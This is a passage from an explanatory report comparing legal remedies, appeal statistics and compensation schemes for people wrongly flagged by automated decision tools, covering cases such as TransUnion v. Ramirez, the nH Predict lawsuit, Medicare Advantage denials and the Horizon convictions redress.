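The Commission withdrew the proposed AI Liability Directive in 2025, which left existing rights to compensation unchanged. The proposal would have made claims easier to prove. Courts could have ordered firms to disclose information about high-risk systems, and could sometimes have presumed that a firm's fault had caused the system's output. A claimant would still have needed a claim for fault under national law, and some countries, including Germany, generally don't allow negligence claims for purely financial loss. Hacker found both this proposal and the draft Product Liability Directive half-hearted. He suggested stricter liability for AI that should never cause harm, such as self-driving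 cars. For tools such as credit scores, which are meant to turn some people down, he suggested only presumptions that a firm can rebut.

### The United States

The United States has no general law on automated decisions. If the woman's fraud score counts as a consumer report, the Fair Credit Reporting Act requires the lender to tell her that it relied on the score. The company that produced the report has to investigate if she disputes an error in her file. She can sue for her actual loss if the company was negligent. If it broke the law wilfully, she can instead claim between US$100 and US$1,000 without proving a loss.

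But some wrongly flagged people cannot sue in federal court. In 2011 a car dealer refused to sell to Sergio Ramirez because his credit report described him as a possible match for someone on a government list of terrorists, drug traffickers and other serious criminals. The credit agency TransUnion had compared only first and last names. Ramirez sued on behalf of 8,185 people with the same kind of alert, and a jury awarded them about US$7,300 each.

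In *TransUnion v. Ramirez* (2021), the Supreme Court ruled by five votes to four that only 1,853 of the 8,185 people in the class could claim damages for the false alerts. TransUnion had sent those people's reports to businesses. For the other 6,332, or 77%, the alert had stayed in the company's files, which the majority compared to a defamatory letter left in a desk drawer. The risk that somebody might see it later was not enough. The woman with the car loan would pass this test because a lender received her score and acted on it, but people whose false flags have not yet been used would not. The rule also gives companies less reason to check their files beforehand, since they must pay for a false flag only once they have sent it out. The Dutch student finance agency's €500 offer is far more generous to people who lost no money.

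Claims against public bodies face other obstacles. Federal law lets people sue state officials personally for violating their constitutional rights, but it generally doesn't let them claim damages from the state itself. Officials also have qualified immunity, which protects them unless earlier cases had clearly established that their conduct was unlawful. This is hard to show when the tool is new, because few earlier cases have dealt with it. Cities don't have this immunity, but a claimant must show that the city's own policy or failure to train its staff led to the violation. Detroit's lack of a face recognition policy therefore mattered to Robert Williams's lawsuit.

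People in Michigan can also claim damages directly under the state constitution, unless the constitution leaves enforcement to another branch of government or an adequate remedy already exists. The Michigan Supreme Court allowed such claims in *Bauserman v. Unemployment Insurance Agency* (2022), the case over the state's MiDAS fraud detection system. The claimants alleged that the agency had taken their property without proper notice or a chance to respond. Because this kind of claim depends on the procedure, claimants do not have to prove how often the software was wrong. The ruling concerns Michigan's constitution and binds only that state's courts.

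Under the AI law Colorado passed in 2024, people turned down for a loan, a job or housing would have received reasons, a chance to correct wrong data, and an appeal with human review if technically feasible. They could not have sued under the law, because only the state's attorney general could enforce it. Lawmakers postponed its start from February to June 2026 while they argued over a rewrite, so the 2024 text is more useful as an example of how such a law could be designed than as a guide to what people in Colorado can claim now.

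### The United Kingdom and Australia

The United Kingdom kept the GDPR's rules after leaving the EU, but the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 loosened those on automated decisions from February 2026. A firm no longer needs one of the three exceptions to automate an important decision, unless it uses sensitive data such as health or ethnicity. The firm must tell the person about the decision and let her respond, obtain human intervention and contest it. The woman could previously have argued that the lender should not have automated the decision at all, but now she mostly has to argue that the safeguards failed.

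A wrongly flagged person can claim compensation for financial loss and distress if a firm breaks data protection law, but claiming on behalf of many people at once is difficult. In *Lloyd v Google* (2021), a case under an older statute, the Supreme Court rejected a claim on behalf of more than four million iPhone users because the claimant had not shown what damage each had suffered. A court can annul an unlawful decision by a public body, but English courts don't award damages merely because the decision was unlawful.

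Australia gives people no general right to a human review or an explanation when a private firm automates a decision. From 10 December 2026, organisations covered by its Privacy Act must describe in their privacy policies the kinds of important decisions they automate and the personal information they use. A person can learn from such a policy that a lender uses software to detect fraud, but not why the software flagged her. The privacy commissioner can order compensation for breaches of the Act. Since June 2025, people have also been able to sue over serious invasions of privacy, but only if the invasion was intentional or reckless, so they cannot sue under this law over a flag caused by ordinary carelessness.

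People in dispute with the Australian government can often go to the Administrative Review Tribunal, which replaced the tribunal that heard the Robodebt appeals. The Tribunal can change a decision but does not generally award damages. Agencies may also compensate people for defective administration even when they are not legally liable. This is one of the few arrangements that could cover a simple mistake that caused only financial loss, but the agency decides whether to pay.

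### The problem of proof

In most of these systems, a claimant has to show that the flag was wrong, that the refusal depended on it, that somebody broke a rule, and that this caused her loss. The firm holds most of the evidence, including the input data, the threshold, the results for similar people and any staff notes. The claimant has a rejection letter and perhaps an explanation from the firm.

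*Beyond Explanation* (Stewart, 2026) gives the example of a person who learns that her risk score was 0.73. She may understand that the score led to the decision, but she cannot check the number or find out whether correcting a disputed fact would change it. Without access to other people's results, she also cannot tell an unlucky but reasonable score from a systematic fault.

Stewart collected 168 legal cases from 19 countries about algorithmic decisions and recorded whether the claimants had obtained evidence about the system. Stewart counted a case as successful if it led to a judgment, an injunction, a formal finding against the defendant or a settlement of at least US$50,000.

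| Access to evidence | Succeeded | Failed | Success rate | Still open |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 45 | 6 | 88% | 1 |
| Partial | 56 | 2 | 97% | 30 |
| None | 1 | 10 | 9% | 17 |

Detailed explanations made no visible difference to whether claimants won. Claimants with access to evidence won about as often whether the organisation had explained its decision in detail or not at all. All four claimants who received detailed explanations but no evidence lost.

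These figures are a poor guide to how much access to evidence would help an average person. Lawyers tend to refuse cases they can't prove, and claimants with strong cases are more likely to persuade a judge to order disclosure, as Stewart acknowledges. Stewart also classified borderline cases as partial access if claimants could make specific, testable claims about the system, and as no access if their claims remained general. Claimants with specific claims would probably win more often anyway. Only 11 cases without access had ended, and the counts differ slightly between parts of the paper.

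The six failed cases with full access were all lawsuits against online platforms. Stewart treats them as evidence that legal immunity can defeat a claimant who has examined the algorithm. But courts dismissed several of them, including *Force v. Facebook* and *Gonzalez v. Google*, before the companies had to hand over evidence. The claimants in those cases alleged how the algorithms worked without having inspected them. The more modest conclusion, that a person without evidence has little chance in court, is plausible even without these statistics.

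### Rights to evidence

Stewart proposes that people should be able to test the tool themselves. A person could ask, within 30 days of an adverse decision, for access to a copy of the version that assessed her. She could then change some of the inputs and see how the score changes. The firm would not have to reveal its code. In one of the paper's examples, a 58-year-old job applicant scores 0.42 against a threshold of 0.60. When she changes her graduation year from 1991 to 2011, the score rises to 0.71. The result would not automatically reverse the decision, but it would give her grounds for appeal, and the employer would have to justify the difference.

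Stewart's proposal lets the applicant decide what to test, whereas under the EU court's similar suggestion in the Dun & Bradstreet case, the company chooses which variations to describe. A company that suspects its tool penalises foreign surnames can describe the effect of income instead.

Testing a tool by changing its inputs would be particularly good at exposing false rules. A Robodebt recipient could have exposed the income averaging by moving all her yearly earnings into the first six months and seeing that the alleged debt stayed the same. Testing is less useful when a tool applies a sensible rule to a false fact. The childminder whom HMRC wrongly believed to have left Britain needed to see the travel record. Changing the inputs would only have confirmed that people who appear to emigrate lose their child benefit. For such errors, a right to see and correct the data is simpler and probably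 more valuable.

One of the proposed grounds for appeal may also be too broad. When a tool uses a threshold, a small, legitimate change in the data can move people near the threshold across it. If every such change allowed an appeal, almost everyone near the threshold could appeal. Stewart would limit the test to changes that should not matter, such as the formatting of a name, and leave disputed cases to an adjudicator.

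Firms could reasonably object to such tests for fraud detection, because fraudsters could use them to learn how to avoid a flag. The proposal therefore limits each person to 50 queries and, for fraud tools, allows access only through licensed representatives. These limits protect the tool but bring back some of the cost and delay that self-service testing was supposed to remove. Firms could also cheat by making the test version behave better than the real one, as some carmakers did with emissions tests, so regulators would have to make unannounced checks.

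If automated decisions became far more common, software could run these tests for large numbers of people at little cost, but somebody would still have to judge whether a difference in scores was justified. Firms could reduce that work by running the standard tests before they use a tool, so that a fault affecting everyone with a foreign surname could be dealt with once rather than in a separate hearing for each person.

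Statutes and judgments don't show how many people use their existing rights. The claimants in the SCHUFA and Dun & Bradstreet cases pursued their complaints for years, but most people who lose a loan or a phone contract presumably look for another provider. Stewart's collection doesn't show ordinary use either, because government agencies and well-funded public interest groups brought 85 of its 120 completed cases. Finding out what happens to everyone else requires counting how many decisions people challenge and how many of those challenges succeed.

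## Appeal statistics: how many people challenge an automated decision, and how many win

An administrative appeal is usually free and rarely needs a lawyer, so a wrongly flagged person is more likely to manage one than a lawsuit. Even so, few people appeal. Some of the best figures come from private insurers in the US Medicare system. Patients and their doctors contest about one in nine of these insurers' refusals, and four in five of those appeals succeed.

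### Five steps from a wrong flag to a repayment

An appeal corrects a wrong decision only if the person affected learns of it, understands that she can challenge it, appeals, wins, and gets back what she lost. The share of people who complete all five steps is the product of the shares who complete each step, out of those who reach it.

The imaginary benefits agency in the first section flagged 49,500 honest recipients. Suppose it sends 80% of them a letter saying they were flagged, 10% of those people understand the letter and appeal, 80% of the appeals succeed, and the agency repays everyone who wins.

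| Step | Share who complete it | People remaining |
|---|---|---|
| Wrongly flagged | | 49,500 |
| Told about the decision | 80% | 39,600 |
| Understand it and appeal | 10% | 3,960 |
| Win and get repaid | 80% | 3,168 |

The agency can truthfully report that four out of five appeals by wrongly flagged people succeed, but only 8% of these people appeal, so appeals correct the decision for just 6.4% of them. Fairer appeal decisions could raise that figure only to 8%, even if every appellant won. If twice as many people appealed, the figure would rise to 12.8%. If the agency added a compulsory stage at which half the appellants gave up, the figure would fall to 3.2%.

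### Medicare Advantage

Medicare Advantage plans are private plans that provide the benefits of Medicare, the US public health insurance for older and disabled people. Nearly all their members need the insurer's approval before they can get certain kinds of expensive care. In 2024 insurers decided 52.8 million requests for approval and denied 4.1 million of them wholly or partly, according to *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026), by the health policy research organisation KFF. Patients or their doctors appealed 11.5% of the denials, and insurers changed their decision at least partly in 80.7% of those appeals. Insurers therefore reversed, at least partly, about 380,000 denials, or 9.3% of all denials.

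For 2025, KFF's *Prior Authorization Metrics Provide New Insights into Insurer Practices, but Gaps Remain* (2026) gives an appeal success rate of 67%. This figure covers only the largest insurers and non-urgent requests, and KFF calculated it differently from the earlier one, so the drop doesn't show that appeals became harder to win. In the same data, the success rate was 47% in privately run Medicaid plans, which serve people on low incomes, and 43% in plans sold through the federal insurance marketplace.

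One possible reason for the difference is that a Medicare Advantage insurer that upholds its own denial must send the case to an independent reviewer, even if the patient does nothing. Federal inspectors have suggested that insurers take the first appeal more seriously because an outsider will check it.

*Medicare Advantage Organizations Overturned Nearly All Appealed Prior Authorization Denials*, a report by the US health department's inspector general, covers requests in June 2024 for admission to skilled nursing facilities, where patients recover after a hospital stay. The 19 insurers in the review refused 12% of the requests. Patients and their doctors appealed 18% of the refusals, and the insurers reversed 95% of those. UnitedHealth reversed 99.7%, according to Becker's *Feds shed light on Medicare Advantage post-acute care denials*. When an insurer reverses almost every refusal that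 is appealed, the outcome of a refused request depends, in effect, on whether anyone appeals and hardly on the merits of the request.

### The nH Predict lawsuit

NaviHealth, a UnitedHealth subsidiary, reviews requests for care after a hospital stay. Its tool, nH Predict, compares a patient with earlier patients and estimates, among other things, how long she will need to stay in a nursing facility. A patient who recovers more slowly than predicted is in much the same position as someone wrongly flagged by a tool that predicts misconduct.

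In 2022 Gene Lokken, a 91-year-old man from Wisconsin, fractured his leg and ankle. UnitedHealthcare paid for about 19 days of rehabilitation, and his family then paid for nearly a year of care until he died, as the insurance critic Potter (2026) recounts in *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn't New. Here's Where It Actually Stands*. His estate and other patients sued in November 2023. They allege that about 90% of appeals against denials like his succeeded but that only 0.2% of patients appealed. The plaintiffs treat the first number as a "90% error rate", and social media posts have since repeated it. But if the second number refers to patients who received a denial, fewer than two denials in a thousand were successfully appealed, and we can infer little about the rest from the outcomes of the appeals.

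UnitedHealth denies that the tool refuses anybody care. In its *Defendants' Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs' Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026), the company says that nurses and therapists may approve care, but only physicians may refuse it, and the physicians don't rely on nH Predict. But the nurses and therapists do use the tool to help choose when to review whether a patient still qualifies. The tool could therefore affect denials indirectly, because a patient who is reviewed sooner can lose coverage sooner. Potter also cites internal documents that set a 2023 target of keeping stays within 1% of the predicted length. If managers enforced that target, the prediction influenced how long patients stayed as well as when they were reviewed.

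Most of the plaintiffs' claims failed in February 2025 because federal Medicare law overrides them. The remaining contract dispute is over whether UnitedHealth broke its written promise that clinical staff and physicians would make the decisions. In March 2026 the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota (2026) ordered the company to hand over documents about the tool's design and purpose, though not its source code or data, and left open whether the tool decides coverage. According to *Plaintiffs Response to Motion to Amend* (2026), one measure of damages would be the amount patients overpaid for their insurance. Using this measure might spare the court from deciding whether each patient needed more care. *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (Elkins, 2026) schedules the case to be ready for trial in December 2027, four years after it began.

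The inspectors' figures can't settle the dispute, because UnitedHealth says that staff stopped using nH Predict for admission requests in May 2023, a year before the period the inspectors studied. The inspectors found that naviHealth refused 14% of requests for admission to nursing facilities, compared with 11% when insurers handled requests themselves. Insurers reversed 97% of the naviHealth refusals that were appealed. Becker's also reports that naviHealth refused 73% of requests for long-term acute care hospitals and 68% for inpatient rehabilitation. UnitedHealth says it doesn't use the tool for either. If that is true, naviHealth refused most of these requests without it.

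Nobody has published how many of the 4.1 million denials involved an algorithm. A bill before Congress would make Medicare Advantage plans report how many requests they deny using technology such as AI. Current rules require a health professional to review any denial based on medical need, so officially no such denial is fully automated.

In a survey by state insurance regulators that did not cover Medicare Advantage, 52 of 76 insurers selling individual health plans reported AI for approving requests and nine for denying them (Humphreys, 2025, *2025 Health Artificial Intelligence (AI)/Machine Learning (ML) Survey Analysis*). These counts may include insurers that were only planning or exploring such use. Software that can only approve requests may still affect denials, because a reviewer may be suspicious of a request that the software didn't approve.

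### Why the success rate is not the error rate

Patients win 81% of appeals, but the share of all denials that are wrong could differ, because patients with strong evidence or a determined doctor are more likely to appeal. Insurers never review most of the other denials. Both columns below are consistent with the 2024 Medicare Advantage figures, assuming that appeals are always decided correctly.

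| Per 1,000 denials | Few errors | Many errors |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong denials | 100 | 800 |
| Wrong denials that patients appeal | 93 | 93 |
| Correct denials that patients appeal | 22 | 22 |
| Success rate on appeal | 81% | 81% |
| Wrong denials that stand | 7 | 707 |

In the first column, almost everyone with a good case appeals, while in the second, people appeal roughly at random. On the same assumption, the appeal figures alone are consistent with any error rate between 9.3% and 97.8%.

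A successful appeal does not prove that the refusal was unreasonable given what the insurer had seen. As KFF points out, the doctor may have left a document out of the first request. Success rates also vary with the kind of care. In the month when insurers reversed 95% of the nursing facility denials that patients appealed, they reversed only 36% for long-term care hospitals, according to HHS OIG's *The Three Largest Medicare Advantage Organizations Denied Requests for Long-Term Acute Care*. For inpatient rehabilitation, the American Hospital Association puts the figure at 43%.

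Between 2019 and 2024, the share of denials that people appealed rose from 7.5% to 11.5%, and insurers still reversed the denial in more than eight in ten of those appeals. If all the additional appeals had failed, the success rate would have fallen to a little over half. So some people who would not have appealed in 2019 probably had winnable cases, though the mix of treatments may also have changed.

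Reviewing a random sample of denials, including those that nobody appealed, measures errors directly. The inspector general did this for one week in June 2019 and reported in 2022 that 13% of the denied requests had met Medicare's coverage rules. Successful appeals amounted to roughly 6% of denials in 2019. Even if each corrected a real error, appeals fixed fewer than half of the wrong denials.

People who don't appeal can have the strongest claims. Insurers refused 40% of requests for skilled nursing care from people already living in nursing homes, compared with 11% of requests from everyone else. Many of these residents are presumably too ill to fight a refusal.

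### Disability benefits in Britain

Personal Independence Payment (PIP) helps disabled people in Britain with their extra costs. Officials decide the claims, so its appeal figures are evidence about appeals in general and not about automation. A claimant has to ask the Department for Work and Pensions to reconsider its decision before she can go to a tribunal.

According to DWP's *Personal Independence Payment official statistics to April 2026* (2026), 34% of completed reconsiderations of initial decisions led to an appeal. Some of the other claimants had already won, and the rest gave up. The department conceded 19% of the appeals against initial decisions before a hearing, and 45% of those against its reviews of existing awards, even though it had already looked at each decision twice. A claimant who accepted the second refusal may have missed money that the department would have given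 her without a hearing if she had appealed.

Tribunal hearings overturned 3% of all initial PIP decisions. Across all social security benefits, claimants won 60% of hearings between April and June 2026, according to the Ministry of Justice's *Tribunal statistics quarterly April to June 2026* (2026). Neither figure shows whether the system works, because neither is an error rate. The 3% would be an error rate only if every decision that never reached a hearing were correct, and the 60% covers only people who persisted to a hearing.

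By early 2026, an appeal took about eight months and well over 100,000 cases were waiting, according to Benefits and Work's *Appeal waiting times rise to eight months as backlog builds* (2026). In the following quarter, the tribunal received 55% more cases than a year earlier but closed only 9% more.

### Social media posts and watchlists

Social media users file millions of complaints. The platforms' software mostly scores posts rather than people, but people can lose an account or income when it makes a mistake. Under the EU's Digital Services Act, a platform that removes a post or suspends an account must tell the user why and disclose any use of automation. The user then has at least six months to complain to the platform for free, and the platform may not use software alone to decide the complaint.

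She can also take the dispute to an independent body certified by a national regulator. This costs her little or nothing, and the platform pays the body's fees if she wins. But the platform does not have to follow the decision.

These rules make it easier for users to learn of a decision and appeal it. They help less with compensation. A shop that gets its account back after a month has still lost that month's sales. The Act lets users claim compensation for damage caused by a breach of its rules, but a platform can remove a post by mistake without breaching them.

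Airlines and border officers sometimes stop air travellers repeatedly because their names resemble names on a US government watchlist. A traveller can apply to the Department of Homeland Security's Traveler Redress Inquiry Program with copies of her identity documents. The department can correct its records and give her a number to enter whenever she books a flight, so that the screening system can tell her apart from the person on the list. The program does not compensate travellers for missed flights or hours of questioning.

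The number helps only people who are mistaken for someone on the list. Someone who was wrongly listed has to get the government to remove her name. The department generally won't confirm whether a person is on a watchlist, although US citizens and permanent residents whom it has barred from flying can find out whether they are on the No Fly List. Other people whom officers keep stopping can't tell whether they have to prove who they are or disprove a suspicion.

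### Can appeals cope with many more decisions?

Appeals suit false findings because a reviewer looks at the facts of one person's case and can correct the record before it causes another flag. The appellant doesn't have to prove that anyone broke the law. A reversal can also be quick and cheap, as HMRC showed when it restored thousands of child benefit payments after checking payroll records.

The main objection to appeals is that they leave the work to the person who did nothing wrong, often just after she has lost her income or fallen ill. Organisations can take over much of that work by continuing to pay until they have reviewed the case, or by automatically sending every refusal to a second reviewer, as Medicare Advantage insurers must do after a failed first appeal.

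KFF's *Regulation of AI in Prior Authorization and Claims Review* (2026) describes tools, some of them free, that write appeal letters from a patient's medical records, plan documents and clinical guidelines. If these tools tripled the share of denials that people appeal, Medicare Advantage insurers would have to decide about 1.4 million appeals a year instead of 470,000. Without more reviewers, this could create a backlog like those at the British tribunal and in the Dutch childcare benefits programme. An agency could let software grant clearly valid appeals and leave every refusal to a human, which would also respect any legal right to human review.

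Appeals also fix only one case at a time. Australian officials lost hundreds of Robodebt appeals and kept using the same calculation. A rule could instead require an agency to review a random sample of unappealed decisions whenever appellants win more than, say, half of their appeals against one kind of decision. If many in the sample turned out to be wrong, the agency would have to reopen all the unappealed decisions of that kind. The sample is necessary because the success rate of appeals alone can't show how many unappealed decisions are wrong.

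The inspector general was concerned about the nursing facility denials that nobody appealed. It recommended better data and better first reviews, but did not recommend reopening those denials. For many of the patients, a reversal now would come too late to provide the care, but those who paid for it themselves could get refunds. Refunding a whole group is possible. KFF describes a case in which the US Department of Labor accused a health plan administrator of denying claims in bulk without considering each patient's medical need. The settlement created a fund for people whose claims the administrator had improperly denied.

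## Compensation for wrongful conviction and detention

A successful appeal can free a prisoner, but it does not compensate her for the years she lost. Many countries have separate laws that do, and these are among the oldest arrangements for paying people whom the state wrongly judged guilty or dangerous. Most are no-fault schemes, and the American, English and German ones differ mainly in what the claimant must prove.

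### A price per year in the United States

By March 2025, 39 US states and the District of Columbia had statutes that compensate people for wrongful imprisonment, according to the National Registry of Exonerations' *Compensation for Exonerees* (2025). Most of these statutes require claimants to prove their innocence, either as more likely than not or by the stricter standard of "clear and convincing evidence". Most also require claimants to have been convicted of a serious crime and to have spent time in prison after the conviction.

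A wrongly convicted person can also sue, but must show that officials broke the law and that this caused the conviction. The registry gives the example of a victim who identifies the wrong person. The convicted person may have a good case if the police coerced or misled the victim, but a lawsuit will probably fail if the victim made an honest mistake. The statute is then the only route to compensation.

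The same problem would arise if a face recognition system selected a lookalike and an honest witness then picked that person out of a line-up. But the statute would compensate only people who were convicted. Robert Williams was arrested in Detroit but never convicted, so a statute of this kind would not have compensated him.

The amount of compensation usually depends on how long the person was in prison. The table applies three rates to 13.5 years, the average time lost by people exonerated in 2024, according to Criminal Legal News' *Nearly 150 Exonerations in 2024 Highlight Persistent Flaws*.

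| Law | Rate | Payment for 13.5 years |
|---|---|---|
| Federal (no death sentence) | US$50,000 a year | US$675,000 |
| Texas | US$80,000 a year, plus an annuity | US$1,080,000, plus the annuity |
| Wisconsin | US$5,000 a year, up to US$25,000 | US$25,000 |

Compensation in Wisconsin reaches its limit after five years in prison, so someone wrongly imprisoned for 13.5 years gets about US$5 a day. Texas paid 97 people a total of US$156.7 million between 2009 and 2025, an average of US$1.6 million each, according to Michael's (2025) review of state records in *Texas Has Paid $156 Million to Exonerees Since 2009*.

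Successful federal civil rights lawsuits pay four to five times as much per year of imprisonment as compensation statutes do. Just over half of the lawsuits that exonerated people file lead to some payment, though lawyers will have turned away many weak cases beforehand.

Jeffrey Gutman, a law professor who tracks these payments, had counted 1,331 awards under state statutes by the time of the registry's 2025 update. About 868 people had recovered money through lawsuits or in anticipation of one, and 414 had received both kinds of payment. In total, about 1,785 people had received compensation, a little more than half of those wrongly convicted in state courts, according to the registry. That share is low, given that most of these people had spent time in prison and the authorities had already set aside their convictions.

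Refusals explain only a small part of the gap. States turn down about 14% of applicants, which would be around 220 people, while roughly 1,500 have received nothing. About 9% of the people in the registry never went to prison, and others lost too little time to make a claim worthwhile. Some left prison before their state had a compensation statute and never heard that one was passed later.

Whether people receive compensation also depends on the procedure for claiming it. Oregon's 2022 statute requires claimants to go to court. *Compensation Under the Microscope* (Gutman, 2024) reports that in nearly two and a half years, three of the 27 people who might qualify received payments under the statute.

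Some states also deny compensation to people who contributed to their own conviction, for instance by pleading guilty. This is reasonable for someone who lied to protect the real culprit, but harsh on an innocent person who accepted a short sentence for fear of a long one. That fear is probably stronger when the accusation appears to come from a reliable computer.

### Proof of innocence in England and Wales

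England and Wales use the strictest of the three tests. After a court quashes a conviction, the person gets compensation only if a new fact shows beyond reasonable doubt that they did not commit the offence. The claimant has to meet the same standard of proof as a prosecutor seeking a conviction.

Victor Nealon spent 17 years and three months in prison for attempted rape. The Court of Appeal quashed his conviction after tests found an unknown man's DNA on the clothes the victim had worn. Sam Hallam spent seven years and seven months in prison for murder before new evidence cast doubt on the two witnesses who had identified him. The Justice Secretary refused to compensate either man, though the refusal letters stated that both were presumed innocent and remained so.

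In *Nealon and Hallam v. the United Kingdom* (2024), two men argued that refusing them compensation violated the presumption of innocence. The European Court of Human Rights ruled against them by 12 votes to 5. The majority reasoned that officials may not treat an acquitted person as guilty, but that refusing to pay does not do so, because it means only that the new fact has not proved innocence to a very high standard. The court's press release, *Rejection of claims for compensation for miscarriage of justice did not breach* (2024), adds that the UK was free to decide which people with quashed convictions should qualify.

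The judgment leaves open whether the test is a good one. In 2011 the UK Supreme Court chose a more generous test by five votes to four, and Parliament replaced it in 2014. Scotland still uses the older test, as does Northern Ireland in most cases. The Law Commission, the official body that reviews the law of England and Wales, has proposed a different test.

| What the new evidence shows | 2011 test | Test since 2014 | Law Commission's proposal |
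|---|---|---|---|
| The person certainly did not do it | Paid | Paid | Paid |
| No reasonable jury could convict, and innocence is probable but not certain | Paid | Not paid | Paid |
| The conviction is unsafe, but a jury might still convict | Not paid | Not paid | Paid only if innocence is more likely than not |

Nealon and Hallam might also have lost under the 2011 test. Lord Mance, one of the UK Supreme Court judges who rejected their appeal, thought the Court of Appeal had found only that their convictions were unsafe.

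Lord Brown, who was in the minority in 2011, gave the best argument for a strict test. He accepted that it would leave out a few innocent people, but preferred this to compensating a considerable number of guilty ones. How many innocent people it leaves out depends on how strong the evidence of innocence usually is. Suppose 100 people have their convictions quashed, and each is 80% likely to be innocent. None of them can prove innocence beyond reasonable doubt, so the strict test denies payment to about 80 innocent people to avoid paying about 20 guilty ones. If the likelihood of innocence were closer to 20% in most cases, Lord Brown would be right. Nobody has measured how likely innocence usually is in these cases, and it would be hard to measure.

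A strict test also assumes that innocent people have a way to prove their innocence. In *Dumont v. Canada* (2010), which the Strasbourg judgment summarises, a court had overturned a man's conviction because the victim came to doubt that he was the attacker. Canada refused to compensate him because he had not proved his innocence. The UN Human Rights Committee found that Canada had violated his rights, partly because it had no procedure for reopening the investigation and possibly finding the real attacker. A benefits agency that asks people to disprove an old suspicion puts them in a similar position if only the agency has the records.

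Only 7% of applicants in England and Wales succeeded over eight years, according to *David Pojur*, a page by Lincoln House Chambers, where one of the applicants' barristers practises. Some applicants presumably fail on grounds other than the innocence test, because the law also requires a new fact and an appeal outside the normal time limit. The 14% refusal rate in the United States is therefore not directly comparable, but the difference is large.

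Awards are also capped. The limits were £1 million for people who had spent at least ten years in prison and £500,000 for everyone else when the government announced in July 2025 that it would raise both by 30%.

The Law Commission began to review compensation in late 2024, as part of a wider project described in its *Criminal Appeals* (2025). It argues that people who can prove their innocence on the balance of probabilities should be compensated. It planned to publish its final recommendations in 2026, according to City AM's *Law Commission proposes criminal appeal reforms as CCRC faces fire*. Hewitt (2026) argues in *Compensation for miscarriages of justice in England and Wales* that the current test is still open to legal challenge, so the law may change without waiting for Parliament.

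### Payment by the day in continental Europe

The European Court of Human Rights found that at least 21 European countries, including Germany, do not require proof of innocence for compensation after a conviction is quashed. Germany also compensates people who were never convicted.

Under Germany's Act on Compensation for Criminal Prosecution Measures, the state owes compensation to someone it detained before trial if the court acquits her or the prosecutor drops the case for lack of evidence. She does not have to prove her innocence or show that the detention was unlawful. The court that acquits her also decides whether the state has to pay, and she then applies to the prosecution service for the money. The state can refuse if she caused the detention herself, deliberately or through gross negligence.

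A 2020 amendment set the payment for the detention itself at €75 for each day or part of a day. The detained person can also recover lost wages and other financial losses, but has to prove them.

In the Netherlands, an acquitted person can ask the court for compensation, and the judge awards what seems fair. In recent years, judges' guidelines have set €130 for a day in a police cell and €100 for a day in a remand prison. These rates are higher than the German rate, but Dutch judges have more freedom to refuse compensation.

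Take a man whom the police hold for three days and who then spends 97 days in a remand prison before a court acquits him:

| Law | Calculation | Payment for the detention |
|---|---|---|
| Germany, 2020 rate | 100 × €75 | €7,500 |
| Netherlands, guideline rates | 3 × €130 + 97 × €100 | €10,090 |
| England and Wales, miscarriage of justice scheme | No conviction | Nothing |
| Typical US state statute | No conviction | Nothing |

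In England or the United States he could still sue over unlawful conduct.

Daily payments are modest. Germany pays €525 for a week in jail, plus any proven losses, while Randal Reid settled for US$200,000 after nearly a week in a US jail. But Reid needed lawyers and evidence of a legal wrong, which a person acquitted in Germany does not need, so the German system can pay many people whose cases no lawyer would take on.

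Compensation for wrongful detention works best when the person was detained on suspicion of a past crime, because a trial can decide whether they committed that crime but not whether a prediction of future crime was correct.

### Horizon: hundreds of convictions quashed at once

Wrongful conviction laws usually handle cases one at a time. The UK had to look for a faster process after the Post Office scandal, in which courts convicted hundreds of subpostmasters because of false shortfalls in the Horizon accounting system.

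Parliament quashed the convictions together on 24 May 2024, without asking subpostmasters to prove their innocence and without a judge reviewing the individual cases. The government's open letter, reproduced in Caithness Business' *Post Office Horizon System Offences Act 2024*, lists the conditions for quashing a conviction. The Post Office or the public prosecutor must have prosecuted the person for an offence such as theft, fraud or false accounting in connection with Post Office business between 1996 and 2018, and the person must have worked in a branch that used Horizon.

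The UK Parliament's *Post Office (Horizon System) Offences Act 2024* makes the government responsible for finding the convictions it covers. The Ministry of Justice's *Quashed convictions management information* (2025) reports that the Post Office and the Crown Prosecution Service supplied 944 records of people who might qualify in England and Wales, but 40 contained too little information for officials to trace the conviction.

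By late 2025, officials had assessed 1,002 people and found that the Act had quashed at least one conviction for 611 of them. Beyond the Vote's *Letter from the Minister for Victims* (2026) adds that they had notified 574 of these people and recognised 29 people as eligible only after an initial assessment. A similar Scottish law had quashed 64 convictions by February 2026, according to the Scottish Government's *Post Office (Horizon System) Offences (Scotland) Act 2024 implementation* (2026).

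The police also remove the quashed convictions from their national computer, so they will not show up in future criminal record checks. If they did, someone could lose a job long after receiving compensation.

Quashing convictions by category has two drawbacks. It probably clears some people who did steal, because Parliament did not try to separate them from the innocent. It also leaves out people just outside the category. The Act does not apply if the Court of Appeal had already considered the case, so a subpostmaster who had appealed early and lost was worse off than one who had never appealed. The Act also does not cover prosecutions by the Department for Work and Pensions, which brought about 100 benefit fraud cases against subpostmasters. Computer Weekly's *‘It beggars belief’ as DWP ‘drags its heels’ over subpostmaster prosecutions reviews* (2026) reported in July that reviews of those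 cases had been slow.

Many subpostmasters had pleaded guilty, often hoping to avoid prison. The strictest American statutes would have denied them compensation for that reason, and the ordinary English test would have required each of them to prove that the money had never gone missing. Those tests would have worked badly for people whose main problem was that they could not examine the software.

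### Fixed sums and individual assessments

A person with a quashed Horizon conviction receives £200,000 once the government has checked her identity and she has signed a statement meant to prevent fraud. She can then accept another £400,000 to settle the claim, for a total of £600,000, or ask for a detailed assessment of her losses. If she submits complete evidence for an assessment, she gets another £250,000 while she waits. Under the government's guidance, *Horizon Convictions Redress Scheme (HCRS)*, she can still switch back to the £600,000 settlement within three months of the first offer.

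This last rule removes much of the risk of asking for an assessment. Suppose a claimant is offered a fixed sum of £600,000, and an assessment has a 20% chance of awarding her £900,000 and an 80% chance of awarding £400,000. If she can return to the fixed sum, she can expect £660,000 on average (0.2 × £900,000 + 0.8 × £600,000), so an assessment is worth requesting. Under the Dutch schemes for parents and students, people who choose an individual assessment lose the fixed offer. With the same odds, she could expect only £500,000 from an assessment and would do better to take the fixed sum.

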